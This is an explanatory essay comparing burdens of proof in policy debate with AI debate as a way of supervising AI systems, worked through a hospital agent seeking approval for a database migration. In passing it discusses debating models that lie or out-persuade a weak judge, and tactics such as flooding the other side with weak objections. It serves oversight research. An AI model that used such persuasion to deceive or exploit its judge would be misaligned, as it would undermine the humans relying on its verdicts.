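# The burden of proof in policy debate and in AI debate about proposed actions

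## What policy debate and AI debate ask of each side

Policy debate is a competitive activity common in American high schools and colleges. One team of two proposes a change in government policy, and another team of two argues against it before a judge. AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two AI models argue with each other and a human, or a weaker model standing in for the human, decides which one won. It is meant to help the judge with questions the judge could not settle alone.

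Policy debate and AI debate both use a judge, but they divide the work between the two sides differently. In policy debate, the team that wants a change has to make a case for it, and the opposing team has to answer that case. The original AI debate game gives both models the same job. This difference matters when an AI system asks for permission to act, because somebody then has to decide whether the system must show that the action is good or an objector must show that it is bad.

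### A round of policy debate

A round starts from a resolution, a sentence recommending some government action. High school teams across the country debate the same resolution for a whole school year. For 2026–27, NFHS (2026), the federation of state high school associations, announced the resolution that the federal government "should establish national health insurance in the United States". The affirmative supports the resolution and the negative opposes it. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), the rulebook of the country's largest school debate organisation, each team argues both sides, so a team may defend national health insurance in one round and attack it in the next.

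The affirmative chooses a plan, a specific action that falls under the resolution, and defends that plan rather than everything the resolution could mean. This year, the plan might be a single public insurer that covers every resident from a fixed date. The argument is then about the plan. The affirmative has to show that the government should adopt it. Under an assumption that debaters call fiat, the affirmative does not have to show that Congress ever would, as the National Speech & Debate Association explains in its introduction to the event.

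The affirmative's case traditionally covers five points, called the stock issues. Harms are the problems in the present system, such as patients who go without treatment because they cannot pay. Significance is how serious or widespread those problems are. Inherency is the reason the problems exist and will persist unless policy changes. Solvency is the plan's ability to fix them. Topicality is whether the plan is an example of the resolution; a plan to train more nurses might do a lot of good and still fall outside the resolution.

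The affirmative must establish all five, and according to the National Speech & Debate Association, the negative wins the round by defeating one. The negative can also argue that the plan would cause new harms that outweigh its benefits, or offer a rival proposal, called a counterplan. In practice, some affirmative teams skip the five headings and just argue for the plan's advantages. NCFCA (2025), a Christian debate league, advises its judges that there are several reasonable ways to decide a round and that the debaters may argue for one of them.

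The round has eight speeches. The high school times below come from the national association, and the college times come from the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026). The tasks follow Snider's outline for students in *A Policy Debate*. In a "constructive" speech, a team may make new arguments. A "rebuttal" is a shorter speech for disputing the arguments already made.

| Speech | High school | College | Main task |
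|---|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Set out the problem, the plan and why the plan will work |
| First negative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Attack that case and open new objections |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Defend the case and attack the objections |
| Second negative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Press the objections; last chance for new negative issues |
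| First negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Press a different set of issues from the speech before |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Answer every negative issue |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Pick the winning issues and weigh them |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Pick the winning issues and weigh them |

Each side speaks for 26 minutes in a high school round, but the affirmative speaks first and last, while the negative gives two consecutive speeches in the middle. Those two speeches total 13 minutes, with only a period of questioning between them, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer both. In college, the two speeches total 15 minutes and the affirmative has six minutes to answer.

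After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Snider recommends first finding out what the other team means, then drawing out answers to use against it later.

At the end of the debate, the judge fills in a ballot. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, a guide for volunteers, tells judges to keep their own opinions of the topic out of the decision, name a winner, score each speaker separately, and write down reasons that refer to arguments from the round. In the association's *Policy Debate Ballot*, a filled-in sample, the judge votes negative because the harms that the negative predicted had weakened all of the affirmative's advantages. The judge also tells the affirmative to try to answer the three objections it had not addressed.

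The National Debate Tournament requires each judge to name one side as "sole winner". If a judge has not decided within two hours and 45 minutes of the start of a preliminary round, a coin toss decides that judge's vote, and the result is final. A judge who is still undecided therefore needs a rule for choosing a side. Debaters call this rule the presumption, and it usually favours the side against change.

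In policy debate, a ballot records which team argued better. It isn't evidence about whether a policy such as national health insurance is a good idea, and nobody treats it as evidence because the teams switch sides. The judge in an AI debate has to do more, because the verdict must reflect which side is right.

### The debate game for AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem of training a model on human judgement. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on a human's opinion, the human has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad. People can sometimes do this easily even when the task itself is hard. For example, most people cannot program a simulated robot to do a backflip, but they can recognise one. In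 a large program or a proof that runs to thousands of pages, however, a flaw may be too subtle for the human to notice.

One remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws. But the human may not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and then somebody has to point out what is wrong with the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed to let the two models carry on in this way until the dispute comes down to something the human can check. Their game has five steps:

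1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which model won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one model's gain is the other's loss, and each model tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, and the authors suggest something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

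"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and the judge now sides with her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. No one lists all the considerations for and against each place. The debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge's confidence halfway along does not affect the result. The single line is informative because each debater had every reason to pick the best move available. A debater who abandons its answer midway ("Wait, no…Hawaii!") should lose.

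All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder for a debater to lie than for its opponent to expose the lie. If the claim is true, a dishonest answer is likely to lose, and a model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. The game rewards whichever model persuades better if the claim is false for some kind of question or judge, and training then makes the models more persuasive. Irving and colleagues treat the matter as empirical and worry in particular about judges who believe what they already wanted to believe.

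Irving and colleagues proposed to train the debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both sides. The opponent improves along with the model, so neither side falls far behind. This matters because a debater much stronger than its opponent might get away with lies that the opponent cannot refute. Programs such as AlphaZero had learned to play Go this way. Go also shows how a weak judge can be good enough. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by a master is sound, but can count the score once two masters have finished the game.

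The debates produce a training signal. After training, the model can give its answer at step 2 without a debate. OpenAI's short announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and does not guarantee that the resulting behaviour will hold up in unfamiliar conditions.

The paper's abstract has the game begin with "a question or proposed action", so actions were part of the idea from the start. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, the paper proposes one debate per action during training. Both models put forward an answer, both may attack, and the judge applies the same test to each, so neither model is assigned to propose or to object. OpenAI's announcement makes the game sound more like policy debate, with one side proposing and the other objecting, because it introduces the idea as asking an AI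 "to point out flaws in any proposed action".

The paper also treats the one remaining inequality, that one side must speak first, as a defect to measure and correct, whereas in policy debate the order of speeches is part of the design. It suggests that the models could speak simultaneously or debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, or that the second speaker could receive or give up some points, as in Go.

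AI debate differs from competitive debate in two more ways that affect the burden of proof. The models choose their own answers, and may agree, instead of defending assigned sides. A model can also win by exposing a single flaw in its opponent's argument, whereas competitive debaters lose ground for every argument they leave unanswered. When a question stays unresolved, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a model that admits ignorance, provided that it can defend the admission against its opponent. Either model may therefore argue that the answer can't be known, and no standing rule counts doubt against one of them.

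### Rival answers, a critic, or no opponent

Researchers have since tried several versions of the game, three of which matter most here. In the version closest to the original, two debaters defend rival answers and the judge chooses between them. Many experimenters assign the answers, so one debater may have to argue for an answer it would not have given unprompted.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used another arrangement, with a proposer and a critic, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where weaker models judged the work of stronger ones on programming and logic problems. The proposer writes a solution and argues for it. The critic reads the solution, states whether it agrees, and argues for that position. Neither may change position during the round, and in each exchange they speak simultaneously, seeing only what came before. The judge then decides only whether the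 proposer's solution is correct. The critic offers no solution of its own, so it has no counterplan, and unlike a negative team in policy debate, it is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues describe the critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

In consultancy, one model argues to the judge without an opponent, and the judge accepts or rejects the argument. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline to find out what an opponent adds. The comparison is fair only if the consultant argues for an answer it actually produced. A consultant assigned to defend a wrong answer gives the judge little help, so almost any method will look good in comparison. Elasky and colleagues therefore use "open" consultancy, in which the model defends its own solution.

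A proposer is much like an affirmative team with a plan, and a critic is much like a negative team. The resemblance is easy to overrate because separate roles determine only who speaks about what. They leave open how much the proposer must show, whether the critic's silence on a point counts as agreement, and how a judge who is still undecided after hearing both sides should rule.

### An action waiting for approval

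An AI agent that manages a hospital's computer systems proposes to move the appointment records to a new database tonight. A second model examines the proposal, and a judge who cannot read all the code must approve or refuse it.

If the models gave rival answers, the second model would also have to recommend something, such as waiting until the weekend, and the judge would pick the better recommendation. In consultancy, the judge would hear only from the agent. With a proposer and a critic, the second model might report that the program doing the move drops every appointment that has no room number, and the agent would reply. The code is too long for the judge to read, but Irving and colleagues allow for long answers by having the debaters show the judge small extracts, which works only if the extracts cannot be faked. Ten lines of the program might be enough to settle whether it drops those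 appointments.

The hospital's decision differs from the 2018 game in that the verdict determines whether the records move. In the game, the verdict helps train a model, and a mistake is one bad training example among a great many.

The agent and its examiner can have different obligations to the judge. Some obligations concern what a side must say. For example, the agent might have to produce a tested backup before anyone listens to it, or the examiner might have to name a specific fault. Others concern what a side must answer, so that an objection the agent ignores counts against it. A third kind determines who loses when doubt remains, which at the hospital means whether the move goes ahead if the judge is undecided. Each kind can be divided equally or unequally between the two models. For each, does placing more of the obligation on the model that proposes the action make the judge's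 verdicts more accurate, or does it only give one of the models something to exploit?

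## Burden of proof and presumption

A rule that puts "the burden of proof" on the hospital's agent is ambiguous, because debaters and lawyers would say the agent had failed to meet that burden in any of several cases. The agent might not specify which records tonight's move will affect. It might specify them but give no evidence that the move will work. Its evidence might leave the judge undecided, or show only that success is likely when the hospital wanted it to be almost certain.

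### One name for four things

The affirmative team must first commit to a written plan. If it merely favours national health insurance, the negative team has to guess what to attack, and the affirmative can change what it means whenever an objection succeeds. Ehninger and Brockriede say in *The Anatomy of a Dispute* that a challenger must both show that the present arrangement should go and specify what should replace it.

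The burden of production is the duty to present a case strong enough to need an answer. A civil court relies on the parties to bring evidence, so some rule has to determine who brings it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a plaintiff who has this burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence. Debaters call a case that meets the burden "prima facie". Ehninger and Brockriede define a prima facie case as one that any reasonable judge would consider strong enough to stand until somebody refutes it.

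The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge is still undecided at the end. In the US Supreme Court decision *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor (2005) attributes some of the confusion about "burden of proof" to lawyers' long use of the term for both production and persuasion. The case concerned only the burden of persuasion. Montgomery County, Maryland, had offered Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, a place in either of two public middle schools. His parents wanted smaller classes and more intensive help, so they sent him to a private school and, at an administrative hearing, asked the county to pay for it. The hearing judge put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the county. After a federal court moved the burden to the county, the hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually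 put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a guide for new debaters, compares presumption in debate to criminal trials, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and to civil trials, where a preponderance of the evidence is enough. The accusing side has the burden in both, but the standards are very different.

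The standard of proof and the burden of persuasion affect different rounds. Suppose the judge assigns probability *p* to the plan being better than leaving things alone, and the standard is *t*. The affirmative wins if *p* is above *t* and loses if *p* is below it. The burden of persuasion matters only when the two are equal. At the ordinary civil standard, *t* is 0.5 and the affirmative loses an exact tie. If *t* rises to 0.9, the affirmative also loses every round in which *p* falls between 0.5 and 0.9, even though the judge thinks the plan is probably good. The higher standard causes those losses, though people often attribute them to the burden. Ehninger and Brockriede nearly merge the standard and the burden when they define the burden of proof as a margin of proof above equilibrium.

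In *Schaffer*, O'Connor doubted that the burden of persuasion would matter often, because very few cases end in an exact balance. But real judges can't estimate probabilities exactly, and one who can't tell 0.45 from 0.55 will treat everything in that range as a tie. The burden therefore matters more when the judge is less discerning. Irving and colleagues designed AI debate for questions that are too hard for judges to decide on their own, so the burden may settle more verdicts there than in school hearings, though only experiments can show how many.

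### Whately's fortress

Debate theory gets its idea of presumption from Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). Whately defined a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground". A claim that has the presumption stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, and the burden of proof lies on whoever disputes it.

Whately insisted that presumption is different from probability. When courts presume a prisoner innocent, they mean only that the accuser has to bring the proof. They don't take innocence for granted, or they would release the prisoner at once, and they don't suppose that most people who come to trial are innocent. In the same way, the law leaves people in possession of their property until someone establishes a claim to it, without estimating how likely they are to be the rightful owners.

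Whately compared having the presumption to holding a fortress. Troops who could defend the walls against any attack may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Similarly, a person facing an unsupported accusation should deny it and demand proof. If the person instead collects evidence of innocence, it will often fall short of certainty and may even create suspicion, and people forget that the accuser has offered no evidence.

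Whately also gave existing institutions a presumption, because "a change is not a good in itself". He asked only that the person who wants a change give a reason, which he thought should in fairness include both an actual inconvenience and the possibility of something better. Debaters would recognise these as harms and solvency. The argument doesn't depend on institutions being wise, and he was willing to suppose that most of them could be improved.

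One presumption can also cancel another. Suppose somebody proposes to remove a restriction. A defender can point to the presumption against change, but the proposer can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. The burden of proof then moves to the defenders before anyone has produced evidence about the particular restriction.

Whately thought that holding the presumption could be a disadvantage. People who have inherited a belief often don't know the reasons for it and first think about it when they hear an objection. They then suppose they must give it up unless they can answer every objection. Whately quotes Samuel Johnson's reply, that there are objections to a plenum (space completely filled with matter) and objections to a vacuum, "but one of them must be true". If every option has faults, finding a fault in one does not show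 which is best. A judge at the hospital could overlook this by listening to a long list of faults in the proposed move without asking what is wrong with the database already running.

### Natural and artificial presumption

Ehninger and Brockriede illustrate presumption with two men at a bus stop on a hot afternoon. Mr. N is standing in the only patch of shade. Mr. A arrives and says the shade is rightfully his. Mr. N has the presumption because he is already there, regardless of whether he ought to be. If they argue to a draw, Mr. N stays in the shade.

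The judge's decision depends on when the bus comes. If it comes before Mr. A has given any reasons, the judge would have to decide for Mr. N. If it comes just after Mr. A has made a prima facie case, the judge would decide for Mr. A. If it comes after Mr. N has successfully attacked that case, the judge would decide for Mr. N. The obligation to speak next therefore passes back and forth, while the burden of proof stays with Mr. A throughout. Smelko and Smelko apply the same reasoning to a policy round, where a complete first affirmative speech overcomes the presumption and the affirmative would win if the debate stopped there.

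Mr. N's presumption is natural because it belongs to whatever already exists. Ehninger and Brockriede call a presumption artificial when people assign it by agreement, as with the presumption of innocence. Rutledge (2000), in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo*, adds an example from baseball, where a tie between the runner and the ball goes to the runner, though the rule could just as easily have favoured the fielding team.

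An artificial presumption can also favour the person asking for something. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to claims for certain workers' benefits, including benefits for miners with black lung disease. O'Connor explains in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich* that under this rule the claimant won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, so the opponent of the claim had the burden of persuasion.

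In the original account of natural presumption, Ehninger and Brockriede hold that presumption describes a situation and never evaluates it. Rutledge, however, writes that whatever is closer to the natural state of things "is probably best". This is a claim about probability, and Whately said that a presumption is not such a claim. Rutledge's claim may hold in many cases, but it needs evidence. A judge who accepts it has grounds to favour the existing arrangement even before considering whether the debate is tied.

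An AI debate over a factual question usually has no natural presumption. If two models disagree about whether a program sorts a list correctly, neither answer is the status quo. The designers can assign an artificial presumption, for example by treating the program as wrong until the proposer shows otherwise. The hospital's database is already running, so a debate about changing it does have a status quo, which is to leave the database alone.

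### What the negative has to prove

The burden of proof is on the affirmative, but in practice debaters also follow the maxim that whoever asserts must prove. A negative team makes many claims of its own, so it has to prove those as well as cast doubt on the affirmative's case.

In policy debate, a disadvantage is an argument that the plan would cause some new harm. Smelko and Smelko break it into three or four parts. For example, if the negative argues that a single public insurer would make patients wait longer for treatment, it has to show that waits are not about to lengthen anyway, which debaters call uniqueness. It also needs a link, such as evidence that the plan would cut doctors' pay, and probably an internal link showing that lower pay leads doctors to retire early. Finally, it has to establish the impact, that the longer waits would be bad enough to outweigh what the plan achieves.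 Smelko and Smelko think the link to the plan is usually the weakest point.

To make a topicality objection, the negative defines a word in the resolution, explains how the plan violates the definition, argues that the definition is reasonable, and explains why the violation should decide the round. But Smelko and Smelko also tell affirmative teams that they must establish that the plan is topical to win once the negative raises the objection. The negative thus has the burden of production on this issue, and the affirmative has the burden of persuasion. Courts sometimes divide these burdens differently. O'Connor notes in *Schaffer* that a defendant may have to persuade the court of an "affirmative defense", a separate reason for escaping liability.

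The maxim and the affirmative's overall burden can resolve the same doubt in opposite ways. Suppose the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced on whether the insurance plan would drive doctors into retirement, and would reject the plan if it did. Under the maxim, the judge should ignore the claim because the negative asserted it and failed to prove it. However, Smelko and Smelko include the absence of any worse disadvantage in the affirmative's prima facie case. On that view, the affirmative should lose because it has failed to show that its plan is free of a serious harm.

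The hospital would face this problem if the second model's objection was that the move drops appointments with no room number, and the judge still couldn't tell after reading the extracts. A rule that the agent has the burden of proof doesn't resolve it. A better rule would divide the burden, as in a topicality argument. The critic would have to identify the fault and point to the lines responsible, and the agent would then have to persuade the judge that the fault isn't real. A judge could also weigh the objection by how likely it is to be correct, roughly as some debate judges do.

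### When the negative proposes something too

A counterplan gives the negative a burden of proof because the negative is now proposing a change too. It has to supply a text, show that its proposal would solve the problem, and show a net benefit, meaning a reason to prefer it to the affirmative's plan. Smelko and Smelko say that a negative team that offers a counterplan has pretty much abandoned the status quo.

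Debaters disagree about whether presumption then disappears or passes to the affirmative. Smelko and Smelko give an argument that it passes to the affirmative. The negative has admitted that the present system has a problem it cannot solve, so a tie can no longer go to the present system. The judge should therefore return to the moment after the first affirmative speech, when the affirmative was ahead.

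Returning to that moment doesn't really help, because a complete first speech puts the affirmative ahead in every round, and nobody returns to it when an ordinary round ends in a tie. The argument depends entirely on the negative's admission, which shows only that the old default is gone. Rutledge reports a better suggestion from the debate theorist Steven Brydon, that the affirmative may have the presumption if its plan is the smaller change. The negative would then keep the presumption if it answered the single public insurer with a modest extension of existing programmes, but lose it if it proposed nationalising the hospitals on top of creating the insurer. Smelko and Smelko themselves advise beginners to think of presumption as arguably set aside.

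The original AI debate game resembles a counterplan round. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and neither defends staying home. A presumption against change would not help the judge choose between them. If the hospital's second model recommends moving the records on Saturday instead of tonight, both models recommend the move, and the judge needs some other reason to break a tie. The judge might still be able to reject both. In policy debate, too, a negative team may defend the present system and offer a counterplan in the same round, since it may defend anything outside the resolution.

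### What judges think they are deciding

How much the burden of proof and presumption matter depends on the judge. Presumption is important to a judge who decides by the stock issues, because any gap in the affirmative's case means the present system stays in place.

*Changing the Game?* describes a later approach, in which negatives asked judges to compare the world the affirmative would create with the status quo and weigh the advantages and disadvantages. Such a judge, often called a policymaker, can also choose a third system that the negative has proposed.

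The two kinds of judge can disagree even when they believe the same facts. Suppose a plan has a 40 percent chance of working, would produce 100 units of benefit if it worked, and has disadvantages worth 10 units whether or not it works. A stock-issues judge who wants solvency to be more likely than not votes negative. A policymaker calculates 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 and votes affirmative. Presumption plays no part in the policymaker's decision because the totals are not equal, and they hardly ever will be when there are several advantages and disadvantages to weigh.

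Comparing totals can also count against change. If the negative adds a disadvantage with a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 50 and the plan's total falls to −20. A judge who required the negative to prove its disadvantage more likely than not would have rejected the argument. The policymaker lets both sides benefit from claims they cannot prove, if the stakes are high enough.

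Under hypothesis testing, the judge treats the resolution the way a scientist treats a hypothesis. The affirmative puts it forward and the negative tries to falsify it. Presumption always lies against the resolution, even if it describes present policy, because the aim is to test it rigorously. A negative that offers a counterplan therefore keeps presumption, since it is giving a reason to reject the resolution and need not commit itself to the alternative.

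If the question is whether the resolution is true, a counterplan that falls under the resolution may prove the affirmative right. The Ethos Debate coaching blog post *What must an affirmative team do to win a policy debate round?* objects that no one actually believes a whole resolution is false, and says judges should decide on the specific plan. Smelko and Smelko report that most experienced national judges already accept counterplans that fall under the resolution, while local judges may not.

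Other judges try not to apply a theory of their own and let the debaters argue about where presumption lies. This is awkward because presumption is used to break ties, and the argument about presumption can itself end in a tie.

AI debate researchers have made similar choices without using policy debate's names for them. The 2018 game requires a comparison. Elasky and colleagues' proposer and critic arrangement is closer to hypothesis testing, which suits a programming problem with a right answer. Actions are different because a flawed one can still be better than the alternatives. A judge who considers only whether the hospital's migration program is correct may refuse a move that would lose three old appointments but prevent the database from crashing next week.

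### Why the affirmative has the burden

Debate theorists give several reasons for putting the burden of proof on the affirmative. Some are reasons to expect better decisions from the judge. Others are about making the contest even for two teams of students, and those don't apply to AI debate without further argument.

**The present system has survived.** Rutledge argues that a system's existence proves some level of viability, and compares careless reform to opening a Swiss watch because the ticking is annoying. One might also suspect that if a proposal were so much better, somebody would have adopted it already. This argument concerns accuracy, so it can apply to AI debate, but only where something has a track record, as the hospital's database does. In a debate about whether a new program is correct, no existing answer has a track record, and the relevant record is the proposer's. If nine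 in ten of its programs are correct, a judge who has learned nothing from the debate will make fewer mistakes by accepting the program than by refusing it. A presumption against the proposer would then make the verdicts less accurate, although it might still be sensible if accepting a bad program did much more harm than refusing a good one.

**Change has unknown risks.** Rutledge imagines a government thinking of invading another country. Neighbouring countries may react, the army may be unable to meet its other commitments, and the invasion may take money from a vaccination campaign. Rutledge would let a judge consider such risks even if the opposing team never mentioned them, and would give them more weight when the change is more sweeping. This reason seems to me to fit an AI proposing an action best, since neither model is likely to identify everything that could go wrong.

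The argument from unknown risks is much weaker in the 2018 training game, where accepting an answer changes nothing outside the training run. It also applies to refusals, because leaving an ageing database alone has unknown risks too.

**The affirmative chooses the plan.** It can research one proposal for months, while the negative may first hear of it in the round. Between two AI models, this doesn't matter as a question of sporting fairness, but the agent that wrote the migration program may know things about it that the critic does not, and that affects whether the judge hears the truth. The Schaffers similarly argued that the county should have the burden because it knew more than they did. O'Connor answered that Congress had addressed the imbalance by letting parents see the school's records and get an independent evaluation, and by requiring the school to explain in writing which options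 it had rejected and why. The hospital could likewise give the critic the code, the test results and the alternatives that the agent considered. A burden of persuasion helps only when the judge is undecided, whereas disclosure helps in every case, though it works less well if some of what the agent knows is not in any record.

**The affirmative speaks first and last.** Rutledge found no statistics showing that speaking order unduly influences results. In parliamentary debate, where teams get a new resolution each round and about 15 minutes to prepare, the side that speaks first was losing roughly 60 percent of rounds at most major tournaments. If order swayed an AI judge, its verdicts would be less accurate as well as less fair. A presumption would be a poor remedy because it changes only ties, while the bias would affect every debate. Reversing the order, as Irving and colleagues suggested,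 addresses the bias directly.

Every debate round needs a winner, and courts must also reach a decision. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge may not decline to rule because a matter is unclear, and that burden-of-proof rules resolve cases with insufficient evidence. They warn that an AI system that decided such cases without applying the rules correctly would bypass a fundamental part of procedural justice. In AI training, researchers can discard an undecided debate or split the reward. Neither option is available when an action is waiting for approval, because the records will either be moved tonight or not. But since the National Debate Tournament's coin toss also produces a winner, the need for a decision does not by itself favour either side.

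Coaches may also like the burden because it makes students build a complete case. That is a good reason in a school activity, but it is irrelevant to whether an AI judge reaches the right verdict.

The remaining reasons are therefore the present system's record, the unknown drawbacks of change and the proposer's private knowledge. All three vary from one proposal to the next, so they support a heavier burden for an agent that proposes replacing a reliable database with an untested one than for an agent that proposes restoring yesterday's working version after a crash.

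### Objections to presumption

The most common complaint about presumption is that it protects whoever already has power. Rutledge's *The Play Of Presumption* (2002) reads Whately critically and gives the example of a professor marking a student's work. The professor's judgement stands until somebody brings evidence against it, and the student's position in the institution affects how the dispute begins. The paper also cites the rhetoric scholar G. Thomas Goodnight, who asked why presumption should favour permanence and whether keeping things as they are is the less risky choice.

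Ehninger and Brockriede would reply that presumption only describes which side holds which position. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a rule that gives every tie to the existing arrangement favors that arrangement however neutral its wording, and the effect accumulates over many decisions. Whately's reply is stronger, because it allows a presumption against restrictions to cancel the presumption against change. Someone who thinks present arrangements are harmful can argue for a different presumption in that area, but then has to defend it. Rutledge's own reply is that most theorists still prefer a familiar evil to an unknown one until someone gives reasonable proof to the contrary.

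In practice, "no change" often has no clear meaning, because the present system is usually changing already. A negative team that argues for a disadvantage has to predict what will happen without the plan, and Smelko and Smelko's account of inherency requires the affirmative to show that the present system would fail even with minor modifications. Both teams are arguing about a future that nobody has specified. Sometimes they also disagree about which side wants the change. In 1985 one college debate association used a resolution that the United States was justified in giving military support to non-democratic governments. Rutledge cites Brydon's account that affirmative teams pointed out that the country was already doing so and claimed the presumption for themselves.

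*Schaffer* has the same ambiguity. The county was proposing a new placement for Brian, which looks like a plan, but the parents had the burden because they were challenging it at a hearing. O'Connor noted that a school district bringing a challenge would also have the burden. A hospital could unintentionally reverse the burden through its rules for approving the agent's actions. The agent has the burden if it must ask permission for each action, but the critic has it if the agent may act unless the critic files an objection.

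Whately's treatment of the Reformation suggests one way to make the default more precise. The reformers had to justify each change they made, but not what they left as it was. For the hospital, this would mean listing what the move changes and requiring reasons only for those changes. Congress was more direct in the law behind *Schaffer*. The law's "stay-put" provision keeps the child in the current placement during a dispute. The hospital could write an equally specific rule for its database, stating which version keeps running if the judge refuses the move, who maintains it, and when the agent may ask again.

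## The duty to answer and what silence concedes

Suppose the hospital's second model raises three objections to tonight's move and the agent replies to only two. The agent may have no answer to the third, may have thought it too silly to need one, or may have run out of room. By convention, a policy debate judge treats any unanswered argument as true for the rest of the round, whatever the reason for the silence.

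### Dropped arguments

The burden of rejoinder is the duty to answer the other side's arguments. Vancouver Debate's *Burden of Rejoinder* defines it in general as the negative's responsibility to clash with the affirmative's case, which means disputing its arguments directly instead of giving a separate speech on the same subject. In a narrower sense, it is the duty of either team to dispute a claim of fact once the other team has established it.

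The duty to answer falls first on the negative, once the affirmative has made a prima facie case. If the affirmative argues that a single public insurer would cover everyone, and the negative only praises private hospitals, the negative has not answered the argument. If the negative objects that patients would wait longer, the affirmative must answer the objection, and the negative must then respond to that answer. San José State University's student handout *Government and Opposition Burdens* tells the opposing side that its job is to "clash, clash, clash" with every point.

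In a debate, silence counts as consent. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, traces this convention to ordinary conversation, where people take a statement as accepted unless somebody objects. Debaters must answer even a weak objection, though they may reply only that it gives no reason. The judge may not supply an answer that the debaters failed to give. Judges and debaters record the arguments on a flowsheet, a page with a column for each speech, where an unanswered, or "dropped", argument leaves a gap.

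The duty to answer serves the purpose of debate, which Jacobs considers a way of testing claims, and a claim that nobody disputes hasn't been tested. Coaches in the early twentieth century complained of rounds in which the two teams recited prepared speeches without answering each other. Jacobs quotes a 1944 textbook that called this "about the deadliest performance imaginable".

A team that benefits from a dropped argument is supposed to remind the judge of it in later speeches. If it forgets, both teams have neglected the argument, and Jacobs finds no clear answer in the textbooks about whether the argument still counts. An AI judge with the whole transcript would face the same question, because remembering the argument doesn't settle whether it counts.

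### Twelve points and time for eight

Suppose the negative spends three minutes listing twelve reasons why the insurance plan would fail, at fifteen seconds each. The affirmative has a five-minute rebuttal. A decent answer takes a little under 40 seconds, so the affirmative refutes eight points before running out of time. In its last speech, the negative talks only about the four unanswered points. The judge accepts them as true and votes negative.

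Suppose each of the twelve points had only a one in ten chance of being right. If the four unanswered points are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Even if any one of them would be enough to defeat the plan, the judge has voted on a false basis about two times in three. Answering the most plausible points first doesn't help the affirmative, because the convention still accepts the four least plausible ones when they go unanswered. The negative also isn't penalized for the eight bad arguments it abandoned.

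Debaters call this tactic spreading, and it explains why many of them talk so fast. In Radiolab's radio documentary *Debatable* (2016), the University of Kansas debate director Scott Harris describes how it began in the 1960s. One team made eight arguments, its opponents answered only six, and the judge voted against the opponents for missing two. Teams learned to talk faster to answer all eight, and their opponents then made ten, and later twelve. Jacobs cites a 1982 complaint that the average judge could not follow 275 words a minute, and a film-maker's later claim to have recorded debaters speaking at 500. A student in the Radiolab programme objected that long lists of arguments also favour wealthy schools, which can pay people to research them.

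Jacobs reports that almost everybody dislikes spreading and that nobody has found a good way to stop it. It is hard to stop because the team doing it relies on the same duty to answer that lets debate test arguments. Some judges ignore a dropped claim if it came without a reason, but a weak claim with a reason still stands if it is dropped.

The same problem arises when language models debate in writing. A model can write twelve objections almost as easily as one, and if each objection is shorter than its answer, a word limit can leave the other side without room to respond, just as a time limit does in a spoken debate. The hospital's critic could name twelve conceivable faults in a paragraph, and the agent might need a page of code to refute each.

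### One flaw is enough

Irving and colleagues explicitly reject this convention for AI debate and cite the Radiolab programme for the contrast. In AI debate, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, however many other points go unanswered, so listing twelve weak points would give the other side twelve chances to win.

Besides discouraging padding, the rule is necessary for short debates about large questions, as their example of counting prime numbers shows. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't do a million tests. So Alice must state how many of the primes lie below 500,000, which commits her to a count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in two, Bob picks again, and after about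 twenty rounds they are arguing over one number, which the judge tests.

At every step, Bob responds to only one of the two ranges. If he had to respond to both, he would face four ranges in the next round, then eight, and eventually a million numbers. It doesn't matter whether the ranges he passed over contained errors, since a single wrong part makes Alice's total wrong.

Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find the rule unnatural. Bob might make one emotionally convincing point and one duller point, and Alice might show that the duller one was misleading. The judge will be tempted to keep believing the convincing one, so the instructions would have to state explicitly that Alice has done enough. They would also tell the judge to punish a debater caught misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

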